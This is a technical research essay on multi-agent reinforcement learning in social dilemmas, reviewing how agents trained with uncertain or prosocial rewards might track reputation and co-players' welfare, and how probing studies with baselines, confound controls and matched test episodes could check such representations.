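*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) comes closest to showing that agents can form reputations themselves. Baker changed the training games so that agents shared rewards in ways they could not be sure of. He gave them no labels and no reward for reciprocating.

At the start of each training episode, Baker divided the agents into random groups and drew random weights for how much each one's reward counted for the others in its group. Agent i then learned from

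r̃ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where the weights Tᵢⱼ in each row add up to 1. Each agent saw a noisy copy of the weights and was told how noisy it was. The amount of noise varied independently between agents and relationships, so one agent could be fairly sure that another shared its interests while the other had little idea.

The payoffs in his prisoner's dilemma were 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and −2 for being exploited. Suppose an agent gives weight w to its own reward and 1 − w to its partner's. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2, compared with 2 for cooperating. In a single round, the agent does better by cooperating if w is below 2/3, and the same threshold applies against a defector. Agents cannot see exactly which partners are below the threshold, so they have a reason to watch their partners' behavior.

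For testing, Baker returned the agents to the ordinary selfish game by removing the reward sharing and the noise, and told them about the change. In the two-player version, the agents still cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained without shared rewards always defected.

The reputation experiment used three agents. At every step, two agents chosen at random played a round, and all three could observe the moves. Each agent had an identity vector of 16 random numbers, redrawn every episode so that the trained weights could not store which agents were trustworthy. The policy had a recurrent layer of 128 units.

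Baker ran two tests:

- In *Hold Out*, he replaced one agent with a constant defector or a constant cooperator. The agent under test watched until the last step and then played this replacement for the first time. Agents trained with uncertain preferences defected much more often against the defector. Selfishly trained agents, and those trained with shared rewards but no uncertainty, learned no reciprocity here.
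- In *Prior Rapport*, the agent under test first played a few rounds with another trained agent. That partner then played a constant defector, and finally the agent under test played both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. It did cooperate more with its old partner, by up to 60% in some training runs, but Baker says the result was "by no means" perfect.

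Agents succeeded in Prior Rapport only when training included uncertainty and frequent games against older versions of themselves. Baker later found that reputation emerged much more reliably if some agents were also given antisocial preferences, though he reports this only anecdotally.

### Does the memory hold a reputation?

Baker concludes that his agents "learn to keep track of reputation in learned memory activations". He infers this from their behaviour and the lack of a built-in reputation system, and reports no probe or intervention. The inference is sound if the agents were responding to something they could no longer see.

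Hold Out may not meet that condition. While the agent under test sits out, the other two play every round, so the replacement has always moved in the round before the final meeting. If the agent's input at the final step includes the previous round's moves, as it does in the two-player version, the agent could pass without any memory by copying the replacement's last move. It could also pass by becoming less cooperative after seeing many defections, whoever committed them. Adding a delay before the final meeting, during which two other players make the same moves in every case, would rule out copying. Also testing the agent against a cooperative bystander would rule out a general drop in cooperation.

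Prior Rapport is more demanding, and it comes close to the case that separates image scoring from standing. The old partner will probably defect against the constant defector once it has been exploited. Both players' last moves would then be defections, and an agent that looked only at last moves would treat them alike. But the agent under test has also played with its old partner, so direct reciprocity could explain the agent's preference for that partner. An image score that adds up several moves could also explain it, because the old partner has cooperated more often. If the old partner kept cooperating with the defector, its last move alone would be enough to explain the preference.

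During training, agents had to work out how far others shared their interests, so their hidden states might carry an estimate of Tᵢⱼ, a co-player type, instead of a score for past conduct. Baker's agents generally did better at test time when told that their information was uncertain. This fits the explanation, since uncertainty gives them more reason to rely on others' behaviour. However, the agents still reciprocated when told for certain that nobody shared any reward, which is evidence against it. They may have learned a habit of responding to behaviour that no longer depends on the estimate.

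Probing could help decide between these explanations, but a simple probe for "player 2's reputation" would probably fail even on an agent that tracked reputations perfectly. Baker's network processes each co-player separately and then pools the results, so that the order of the players makes no difference. The memory has no fixed place for player 2, and the agent can connect a reputation with a player only through an identity vector that changes every episode. The researcher could include that vector v in the probe,

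ŷ = vᵀWh + b

where W has 16 × 128 = 2,048 weights. A simpler approach is to wait until the agent meets the player again. The network then receives the player's identity and has to combine it with its memory to choose an action, so an ordinary linear probe can look for the current partner's reputation.

The simulator can supply labels for the partner's last move, its image score, its standing and, in training games, the true Tᵢⱼ. Comparing the four probes on cases where a player refuses a known defector would be much more informative than comparing their overall accuracy. But the results would apply only to the three-player table game. Baker also trained agents in Clean Up and Harvest, where they achieved high collective rewards. He found that uncertainty was unimportant in those games and did not report either reputation test for them.

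## Others' welfare and social value orientation

A co-player's past actions may be a poor guide to its welfare. In Clean Up, a player that spends a whole episode cleaning the river has an excellent record of cooperation but collects no apples. An agent might represent the co-player's welfare instead of its record, or it might represent both.

### Three targets for a probe

A welfare probe could look for any of three things:

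- *the co-player's reward now*, rⱼ,ₜ, which is what co-player j receives at step t;
- *its expected future reward*, Gⱼ,ₜ = E[rⱼ,ₜ₊₁ + γrⱼ,ₜ₊₂ + γ²rⱼ,ₜ₊₃ + …], where γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less;
- *the weight* λ that the agent under study gives to either of these.

A co-player that gets more reward now may get less later. For example, one that eats the last apple in a patch gets 1 now but has worse prospects, while one that is cleaning gets 0 now but may soon have a full orchard.

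The simulator logs the co-player's current reward, so labels for a probe are easy to get. But players eat apples at only some steps, so a probe that always predicts zero could look accurate. The simulator does not log expected reward, so a researcher has to estimate it. They can use the discounted reward that the co-player went on to collect, which depends partly on luck, or restart the simulator many times from the same state and average that reward across the runs. Both estimates depend on how everyone plays afterwards, including the agent under study.

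The weight on others' welfare is a property of the agent under study. A co-player's weight is part of its type, and the agent might represent that too.

### Knowing about welfare and caring about it

Suppose an agent values each action at its own expected reward plus λ times the co-player's. The rewards below are invented, and bold marks each agent's choice.

| Action | Agent's reward | Co-player's reward | Kind, λ = 1 | Selfish, λ = 0 | Spiteful, λ = −1 |
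|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the apple | 3 | 0 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| Leave the apple | 2 | 2 | **4** | 2 | 0 |
| Zap the co-player | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | **4** |

The kind agent and the spiteful agent make opposite choices, but both need information about the co-player's reward to make them, so a probe for that reward could succeed equally well in both. The selfish agent can ignore the co-player's reward here. If the co-player zapped anyone who got ahead, though, the selfish agent's future reward would depend on how the co-player was doing, and tracking the co-player's reward would be useful.

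Hughes and colleagues trained two kinds of agents that use the same information in opposite ways. One loses training reward when it is ahead of others, and the other loses training reward when it is behind. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to guilt and the second to envy. They tested both kinds of agents in small games where two players are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

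In one game, a player can press a button to send all its uneaten apples to the other room. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another game, a player can press a button to remove the uneaten apples of a player that started with twice as many. Envious agents pressed it although they gained no apples. Both kinds of agent received every player's recent reward as an input, so a probe for the other player's reward would probably succeed in both.

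### Formulas for social preferences

Players rarely earn reward at the same step, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards fade:

eⱼ,ₜ = d · eⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + rⱼ,ₜ

where d is below 1. In a group of N players, agent i then learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

with both sums over the other players. The number α sets the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, a co-player that is one apple ahead then costs the agent 1.25 per step, and one that is an apple behind costs it 0.0125.

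Players in these games can also fine each other, which lowers the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In Harvest, a single envious agent among five could make the group's harvesting sustainable by fining the players that ate too much. A selfish agent in such a group has a practical reason to track how far its reward exceeds the envious agent's.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use an angle. If r is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others, the reward angle is

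θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

It is 0° when only the agent earns anything, 45° when the agent and the others earn the same, and 90° when only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle θ*, its social value orientation, and learns from

U = r − w · |θ* − θ|

The weight w was 0.1 in Cleanup and 0.2 in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. McKee and colleagues tested only targets from 0° to 90°, which leaves out spite. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also describes a competitive orientation, a preference for maximising the difference between one's own outcome and others'.

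The formulas differ in how an agent's training reward changes when others earn a little more. The table applies when the agent itself earns something.

| Rule | If the others have less than the agent | If the others have more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight λ above zero | Rises | Rises |
| Inequity aversion (α and β above zero) | Rises | Falls |
| Orientation of 0° | Falls | Falls |
| Orientation of 45° | Rises | Falls |
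| Orientation of 90° | Rises | Rises |

McKee and colleagues call agents with an orientation of 0° individualistic, but the formula gives these agents a mild reason to limit others' rewards, because any reward that others earn moves the angle away from 0° and lowers U. The angle also doesn't depend on the overall level of reward, so it stays the same if everyone's reward doubles.

"The weight" is therefore a single number only under the fixed-weight rule. Under the other rules, a researcher has to choose whether it means the setting (α, β or θ*), which never changes for a given agent, or the momentary effect of a co-player's reward, which can change sign depending on who is ahead.

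### Where others' reward enters the agent

Both training reward formulas include others' rewards directly. The formulas shape the network's weights during training, but the trained network can play without calculating either one.

The agents of Hughes and colleagues receive everyone's smoothed reward as an input at each step, so a probe that decodes these rewards may only be recovering that input. The only observation McKee and colleagues describe is a colour image of the 15 by 15 squares around the agent. In the standard protocol of *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, each agent receives only its own reward. If a probe could decode the current reward of a co-player that was out of view, such an agent would have had to infer it.

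*The value head.* The critic learns to predict the total of the modified reward, so its output mixes the agent's own prospects with the expected penalty:

V = V_own − V_penalty

*Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same structure. Its agent adds a "vicarious" reward to the environment's reward and learns one value function for the sum. The total V can be read linearly from the hidden state because the value head is linear. If a linear probe could also read V_own, subtracting it from V would give V_penalty. But training only requires the hidden state to encode the total. Even if V_penalty were readable, it would measure distance from a preferred distribution, not anyone's welfare.

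*The policy.* Others' reward can affect an action through an estimate in the hidden state, but a habit of helping needs no such estimate.

### Whether orientation is visible inside an agent

The argument that an agent trained to be prosocial must encode its social value orientation in its hidden state depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

*Orientation changes the training reward.* This is true by design.

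*Different training rewards lead to different behaviour.* The evidence mostly supports this. In each game, McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population of 30 agents, whose orientations averaged 75° with a standard deviation of 7.5°. Over 100 episodes, agents with higher orientations cleaned more pollution and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also tended to go to the river while more apples were still in view.

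Identical orientations can lead to opposite behaviour. When McKee and colleagues gave all 30 agents an orientation of 90°, most agents supported the group while a few collected most of the reward. Equality was 0.41 in Cleanup and 0.29 in HarvestPatch, on a scale where 1 means that everyone gets the same reward. They describe the few as acting against their own preferences, but the formula suggests another explanation. Even at 90°, each apple adds 1 to an agent's training reward. If the angle is in radians and nobody's reward is negative, the penalty for a wrong angle is at most w × π/2 per step, or about 0.16 in Cleanup. An agent there that eats more than about one apple every six steps therefore gains more reward than it can lose to the penalty.

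*Different behaviour requires different networks.* If two agents with the same architecture respond differently to the same history, their weights must differ somewhere.

Two agents with opposite social value orientations could have identical hidden states. Suppose both carry an estimate x of what they would gain by leaving an apple and an estimate y of what the co-player would gain, but one scores the action as x + y and the other as x − y. Their opposite orientations would be in the weights of their action heads, where a probe of the hidden state cannot find them.

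*A probe can detect the orientation.* This claim can't be tested within a single agent whose orientation is fixed, even with more data from that agent or a better probe. If the orientation is always 75°, the probe can set all its weights to zero and its constant to 75, and it will be right at every step without using the hidden state. Allchin's recovery score is then 0/0, because always guessing the most common label is already perfect and leaves the probe no room to improve.

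The momentary effect of a co-player's reward varies within an agent, so a researcher can probe for it. Under inequity aversion, however, whether this effect is positive or negative depends only on whether the co-player is ahead. A selfish agent that expects to be fined for being ahead might also represent whether the co-player is ahead.

### Making the orientation vary

One solution is to compare many agents. McKee and colleagues trained 80 mixed populations per game, or 2,400 agents, each with its own social value orientation.

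1. The researcher trains several agents at each orientation, so that chance differences between networks don't coincide with differences in orientation.
2. Every agent receives the same recorded observations. If each played its own games, the more prosocial agents would see more of the river, and the probe could succeed by recognising the scenery.
3. The researcher describes each network by measures that don't depend on how its units are numbered, such as how accurately a probe can read a co-player's reward from it. Unit 17 in one network has no natural counterpart in another.
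4. A model predicts orientation from these measures and is tested on whole populations that it was not trained on, because agents trained together influence each other.

The sample size is the number of agents, however many steps each one plays. With 30 agents and an average activation for each of 128 units, a linear model can generally fit any set of orientations perfectly, even random ones. Repeating the analysis with shuffled orientations would show how much of the score comes from this overfitting. A positive result would show that networks differ systematically with orientation, but not that any one network contains a variable for it.

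The alternative is to train one network on many orientations by drawing a new θ* for each episode and changing the reward to match. The result depends on what the network can observe:

- If it receives θ* at every step, a probe may only be reading the input.
- If it receives neither θ* nor any reward signal, it cannot know its current orientation, and a probe should do no better than chance.
- If it receives θ* for the first 50 steps only, a probe at step 200 tests whether the network has remembered it.

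The third arrangement is the useful one. The researcher could train the probe on orientations of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° and test it on 15°, 45° and 75°, to check that it reads a scale rather than four separate labels. Baker's randomised preferences come close to this design. Success would show that a network can represent its orientation when the task requires it, but an agent with a fixed orientation does not need to.

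### Altruism inferred from behaviour

Researchers can also estimate an agent's weight on others' reward without opening the network. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that an agent in a group of n learns from

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ

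where rᵢ is its private reward, the sum covers the other agents' private rewards, and λᵢ is its altruism. They try to recover both rᵢ and λᵢ.

Observing an agent in one group is usually not enough to determine λ, the weight it places on its partners' gains. Suppose a cook acts as though handing over an onion were worth 3, and its partner gains 4 from it. The cook may like handing over onions and not care about its partner (3 + 0 × 4), like it less but care somewhat about its partner (1 + 0.5 × 4), or dislike the task but care a great deal (−1 + 1 × 4). If the cook then works with a partner that gains nothing from the onion and acts as though handing it over were worth 1, only λ = 0.5 fits both cases.

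Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. If the agents play in equilibrium and each appears in two groups whose members change the course of the game in sufficiently different ways, the observer can identify every λ exactly and every private reward up to a constant.

They tested the idea on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, and on a small kitchen with three cooks, two of whom worked at a time. The table gives the error in estimated altruism, where 1 is the expected error of random guessing. Each method received the same amount of data whether the data came from one group or several.

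| Test and method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Random games, main method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Random games, method that assumes equilibrium play | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Kitchen, main method | 0.008 | 0.076 |

Using several groups helped in every case, though the method that assumes equilibrium play did well even with one group in the random three-player games. It was less reliable in four-player games.

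Mistaking private reward for altruism can undermine attempts to build altruistic agents. In the kitchen, Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with a chosen level of altruism. When they used an earlier method that learned from one group, raising the intended altruism did not help the partner's co-worker and sometimes left the co-worker worse off.

The approach relies on the demanding assumptions that agents know each other's private rewards and that their altruism does not depend on whom they meet. A selfish agent that plays tit-for-tat breaks the second assumption, because it helps cooperators and punishes defectors without giving any weight to their welfare. The experiments also used games small enough to solve without neural networks, unlike Clean Up. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*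 (2026) uses neural networks to estimate how agents weigh several values against each other, so larger games may be feasible.

Behavioural inference can assign a weight to a single agent with a fixed orientation, which a probe cannot do. The inferred weight is the one that best explains the agent's actions, so it could differ from the weight in the agent's training reward, as it might for the few 90° agents that ate most of the apples. The inferred weight also doesn't show whether the network estimates anyone's reward.

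### A trait supplied as an input

*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* describes a single network that plays many characters. A frozen language model turns a written description of a character, or persona, into a vector, and a learned layer reduces it to 64 numbers. These numbers then scale and shift the activations in every hidden layer:

h′ = γ(e) ⊙ h + β(e)

where e is the shortened persona vector, γ and β are here small learned functions, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A probe for the persona would probably succeed, because the design puts the persona into every layer.

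The study tested whether a persona could be recovered from an agent's behaviour rather than its hidden states. A second network took each agent's trajectory as input and matched it to one of ten personas used in training. An extra training objective rewarded correct matches. The table gives the share of trajectories matched correctly; chance is 0.10.

| Game | With the extra objective | Without it |
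|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Clean Up | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0.63 | 0.13 |

Without the objective, the personas' action probabilities differed even more from each other, but it was no longer possible to tell which persona had produced a trajectory. So a trait can strongly affect a network's actions without being recognisable from them. The method also failed on two personas kept out of training. In 11 runs, it never ranked either one first for its own trajectories.

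These personas are not social value orientations. The two kept out of training, "fast mover" and "spinner", describe ways of moving. In Commons Harvest, every agent also received a tenth of the team's average reward, whatever its persona. The policy has no recurrent memory, so it cannot carry a co-player's past reward from one step to the next. If the persona were replaced with an angle that also determined the agent's reward, this system would become the version of the many-orientations design in which the network always receives θ*.

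### Direct probes for co-players' reward

No published study appears to have probed whether agents trained in sequential social dilemmas represent their co-players' reward. Searches of a preprint archive and a biomedical database found none, but did not cover the wider web. Leibo and colleagues wrote that their simple agents "obviously" had no internal variables directly corresponding to the factors that social psychologists use to explain cooperation. They were describing the agents' design and did not test the claim with a probe.

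The closest experiments probe for a co-player's speed or destination rather than its reward. Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to read a partner's speed in a fully cooperative kitchen environment. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) used a linear readout to look for other agents' goals in a task where three agents moved among three landmarks. Each agent's observation included the positions of the landmarks and of the other agents. The readout used the activations of each agent's two hidden layers, recorded over 4,000 episodes, to predict which landmark another agent would occupy at the end of an episode. Knowing where a co-player is going may help to predict its reward, but a probe for the destination doesn't test whether the network represents that reward.

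*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) searches artificial networks for patterns like those of mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. It presents these patterns as a possible foundation for empathy. Such a pattern would show that a network represents its own actions and another's in a similar way, but not that it represents the other's reward, and a spiteful agent could have the pattern too.

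Researchers could instead train the representation directly. The agents in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) estimate named concepts, such as agents' positions and the state of objects, as part of their internal processing. If researchers added co-players' rewards to these concepts, they could check their probes on a network with a known welfare variable. This would not show whether agents learn such a variable from reward alone. McKee and colleagues' agents are better suited to that question, because others' rewards shaped their training but are not among their described inputs.

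## Variables that make a welfare probe misleading

A probe for a co-player's reward would probably score well on existing agents. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, all players eat from the same supply of apples, so they tend to do well or badly together. An agent that tracks the apples for its own purposes therefore carries information about the other players' rewards, even if its network has no variable for them.

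### Apple density

Let g be the density of apples, scaled so that a co-player's reward over some period is

r = g + ε

Here ε is everything else that affects the reward, such as who reached an apple first, and it is independent of g. Suppose the agent's hidden state stores g exactly and holds nothing about ε. The best linear probe for r then simply predicts g, and it explains this share of the variance in r:

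R² = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(ε))

If g and ε have equal variance, R² is 0.5. If the variance of ε is a quarter of g's, R² is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A probe for ε alone scores 0 in both cases. Researchers can run this second probe whenever the simulator logs both r and g, because ε is the difference between them.

The problem gets worse if the target is an average or a total, because the independent parts partly cancel out.

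| What the probe predicts | R² if Var(ε) = Var(g) | R² if Var(ε) = Var(g)/4 |
|---|---|---|
| One co-player's reward | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average reward of six co-players | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| One co-player's total over ten periods at constant density | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| ε alone | 0 | 0 |

A probe for the group's welfare or a co-player's long-run welfare can score almost perfectly even when the agent tracks only apples.

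Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced the same effect in text classifiers. They trained a network to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples without negation words, so it had no need to represent negation. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, a probe for negation scored about 50%, or chance. Its accuracy rose as they increased the correlation.

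Some probes provably rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. The usual penalty on large weights has a similar effect in linear regression. So even if an agent stored a co-player's reward, the weights of a probe for that reward could partly reflect apple density.

### How other variables come to predict reward

*River pollution.* Apples in Clean Up stop growing once 40% of the river is polluted, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). In the version that McKee and colleagues used, pollution also stops accumulating once it has halted apple growth. A selfish agent needs to track pollution to decide whether to visit the orchard, and every other player's prospects also depend on the pollution level.

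*Distance to others.* A co-player among apples is probably eating, while one at the river cannot be. A selfish agent has reason to track where others are, because they compete with it for apples and can zap it. Distance also affects how closely players' rewards are linked in Commons Harvest, because only players in the same patch depend on the same apples for regrowth.

*The agent's own reward.* The hidden state carries information about the agent's own future reward, because the value head estimates that reward from it. In the example above, the two players' rewards have a correlation of 0.5 when the variances are equal. A probe for the co-player's reward would then reach an R² of 0.25 on a hidden state that stored only the agent's own reward, or 0.64 with the smaller variance of ε. Over short periods the correlation can be negative, because two players cannot eat the same apple.

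*The agent's own last action* can make a welfare probe misleading. In Clean Up, a co-player that the agent has zapped earns nothing from apples until it returns to the game, and a memory of the zap is enough to predict this. Cleaning raises co-players' rewards more slowly, by growing apples for whoever is in the orchard.

Time in the episode can make a welfare probe misleading because reward changes with it. In the 2018 version of Clean Up, nobody can collect newly grown apples until someone has cleaned the river. In Commons Harvest, rewards fall as greedy players exhaust the patches. A recurrent network can roughly track time, and a probe can use that information to predict the average rise or fall in reward.

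*Shared weights.* Guo and colleagues let users train all agents with one shared network, which is faster, or with separate networks. Agapiou and colleagues train their agents separately, but their tests can put several copies of one agent in the same game. Two copies standing side by side receive similar images, so they may have similar hidden states and produce similar reward estimates. One copy's estimate of its own future reward is then also a good estimate of the other's, and the probe's score cannot show which of the two the network represents.

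The probe's mistakes can reveal which of these variables it relies on. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that accurate probes often depend heavily on features that only correlate with a concept, and it trains deliberately misaligned probes on false positives for comparison. For a welfare probe, the false positives are steps where it predicts a reward the co-player did not get. If apples are plentiful in most of those steps, the probe is probably detecting apple density.

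### What the standard controls rule out

Several common controls would not expose the agent that stores only apple density.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Does it expose the density-only agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on raw observations | The current image already shows the answer in a form the probe can read | Only if the apples are in view and easy to count |
| Same probe on an untrained network | Random processing of the inputs is enough | Only if the untrained network preserves density as well |
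| Shuffled labels | The probe has memorised its training data | No |
| Limited probe capacity | The probe computes the answer itself | No |
| Partial correlation | A measured confound explains the score | Yes, if the researcher measures density accurately |
| Episodes that separate reward from density | Density explains the score | Yes |

A probe can succeed just because the agent's raw observations already contain the information it predicts. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained linear probes to predict which of 64 squares a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They scored each probe by how far it beat the same probe on the driving policy's raw input. This made the policies easier to compare, because one received a single time step as input and another received five. The same baseline can be used to identify trivial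 successes, such as decoding an opponent's past moves from a language model when its prompt lists them.

A linear probe on raw pixels can be too weak a baseline. An 88-by-88 colour image contains 23,232 numbers, and a weighted sum of them can roughly count green pixels but cannot generally detect that a co-player is next to an apple. A probe on the hidden state could outperform one on the image just because the network has already recognised the objects in it. The researcher should also train a small network to predict the co-player's reward directly from the same sequence of images. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes such dedicated models as an upper limit, since they indicate how much of the answer the inputs contain.

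A probe for payoffs in poker illustrates the problem of a missing baseline. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on records of simulated games and used a nonlinear probe to predict a player's chance of winning. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated chances (an R² of about 0.35), and they conclude that the model had learned some representation of hand strength. But the main text doesn't report how well a probe does on the raw input or on an untrained network. The probe also worked best in the early layers, which are closest to the input, so it may have calculated much of the answer itself from the visible cards.

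A probe can score well even on an untrained network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed a language model for parts of speech. Linear probes scored 97.2% on the model's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on a network that processed the same word vectors with untrained recurrent layers. An untrained recurrent agent can likewise retain traces of past images, so probing one as a baseline shows some of what an agent's memory holds without training. The untrained agent should receive the trained agent's recorded observations.

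Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this "control task" only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

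For a continuous target such as reward, a researcher can follow *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which shuffles the targets ten times and reports 1 − (probe error / average control error). In games, swapping whole reward records between episodes is a better control because each reward keeps its original time step. Any score the probe still achieves on the swapped records shows how much the time step explains.

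*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as evidence that a network encodes the property. The density-only agent is a counterexample. If the variances are equal, its probe scores 0.5 on the real rewards and about 0 on randomly shuffled ones, because shuffling also breaks the link between reward and density. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probe scored 74% on random tags, although its other tests suggested that the probe itself learned little. It questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe itself, not from information in the network.

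Hewitt and Liang limited the capacity of their nonlinear probe by cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. But a probe of the density-only agent needs just one useful weight, so no limit on capacity would expose that agent.

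In a partial-correlation test, the researcher predicts the co-player's reward from the measured confounds, then checks whether adding the hidden state improves the prediction. With an exact measure of g, the density-only agent's hidden state adds nothing. But suppose that g and ε have equal variances, and that the researcher's apple count measures g with an error whose variance is a quarter of g's. The count alone then explains 0.4 of the variance in reward, and adding the hidden state raises this to 0.5. The hidden state appears to contain information about the co-player, even though it holds only density.

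A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and miss an estimate of the co-player's reward that the agent uses. If the agent computes this estimate from density and distance, controlling for both cues and their combination would leave nothing for the probe to detect.

Another control is to change how the network is trained. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks on sentences that were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified tense 78% of the time, compared with 80% after training on mixed tenses and 50% by chance. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. The corresponding control for agents is to compare those trained only on their own reward with those trained on others' reward as well. If a probe scores equally well on both,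 the score is no evidence that the prosocial reward produced the representation.

### Separating reward from what the agent sees

The last control in the table uses test episodes in which the co-player's reward varies independently of apple density. A scripted co-player could stand idle in a full patch, or eat steadily in a sparse one. If g and ε had equal variances in the original data, and the variances of g and r stay the same in the test, the density-only probe scores

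R² = 1 − Var(r − g)/Var(r) = 1 − 3/2 = −0.5

which is worse than always guessing the average reward.

A stricter version changes the co-player's reward but keeps the agent's current observations the same. If the agent has never seen evidence of the change, its hidden state will be identical in both cases, and a probe that uses only that state cannot distinguish them. This version is still useful for checking the data, because a probe that succeeds indicates a leak. To test for a representation, the researcher has to show the agent the evidence earlier in the episode and then remove it.

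An easier but weaker check is to test the probe in a different setting. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on one reasoning task and tested them on others. For one language model, the average score fell from 0.84 on new questions from the same task to 0.65 on tasks of a different type, where 0.5 is chance. If an agent had learned both games, a welfare probe trained in Clean Up and tested in Commons Harvest could still rely on apple density, though not on river pollution.

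One objection is that the fully controlled episodes are unlike anything in the agent's training. If the agent has never met a co-player that ignores ripe apples, its hidden states may be unusual in these episodes, and a probe could fail even if the agent represents reward well in ordinary play.

A welfare probe may fail in an unusual episode because the agent's hidden states no longer work normally, so failures need careful interpretation. Successes are less affected by this problem. If the probe's prediction follows the co-player's reward when density does not, density cannot explain the prediction. To check whether the hidden states still work normally, the researcher can probe them for something the agent certainly tracks, such as the apples in front of it. If that probe also fails, the episode is too unusual to be informative.

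Many tests don't need strange episodes. In the worked example with equal variances, half the variance in reward is independent of density, so ordinary recordings contain many steps where apples were plentiful and the co-player ate little. Melting Pot routinely tests agents with unfamiliar co-players in familiar surroundings, so giving the co-player a new script is a fairly mild change. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) takes a similar approach with language by adding altered but natural-looking sentences to the data used to train and test probes.

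The most complete solution is to include the controlled episodes in the agent's own training. But the experiment then shows what agents can learn when a co-player's reward varies independently, which may differ from what ordinary agents learn.

### A protocol for Commons Harvest

This protocol takes that last approach, with one learning agent and one scripted co-player. In each episode, apples are worth either 0 or 2 to the co-player, chosen at random. The co-player's colour indicates this value for the first 50 steps and then turns grey. The co-player follows the same script in both cases, so its colour can't be used to predict what it will do.

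1. Train several selfish agents, and several under reward exchange, a method included in Guo and colleagues' suite. With two players, an exchange agent learns from U = s·r_own + (1 − s)·r_other. If s is 2/3, the co-player's reward counts half as much as the agent's own.
2. Check whether the exchange agents leave more apples for a co-player that values them. If they don't, they may never have learned what the colour means, and a failed probe would be hard to interpret.
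3. Train a linear probe on ordinary episodes to predict the co-player's reward over the next 20 steps. Run the baselines above, and control for apple density, distance, the agent's own expected reward, its last action and time.
4. Test the probe on two kinds of matched pairs. In the first, the present image is the same, but the co-player's earlier movements show that it is about to harvest in one episode and to leave in the other. In the second, the agent receives the same images except for the co-player's colour in the first 50 steps.

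The table assumes that the co-player eats an average of two apples per 20 steps, with a variance of 2, and that any forecast in the hidden state is perfect. The last two columns give the change in the probe's prediction.

| Content of the hidden state | R² in ordinary episodes | Co-player about to harvest, not leave | Apples worth 2 to it, not 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple density | Under 0.25 | None | None |
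| Apples the agent itself expects to eat | Under 0.25 | None, or a fall | None for a selfish agent |
| Forecast of what the co-player will eat | 0.25 | Rise | None |
| That forecast and the colour, stored separately | 0.75 | Same rise for both colours | Same rise however much it will eat |
| The co-player's expected reward | 1.00 | Rise only if apples are worth 2 | Rise in proportion to what it will eat |

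The fourth row shows why the overall score is not enough. The co-player's reward is the number of apples it eats multiplied by the value of each apple. A linear probe can only add these two stored values, but their sum still explains three-quarters of the variance in reward. Only the matched pairs clearly show whether the network itself has combined them.

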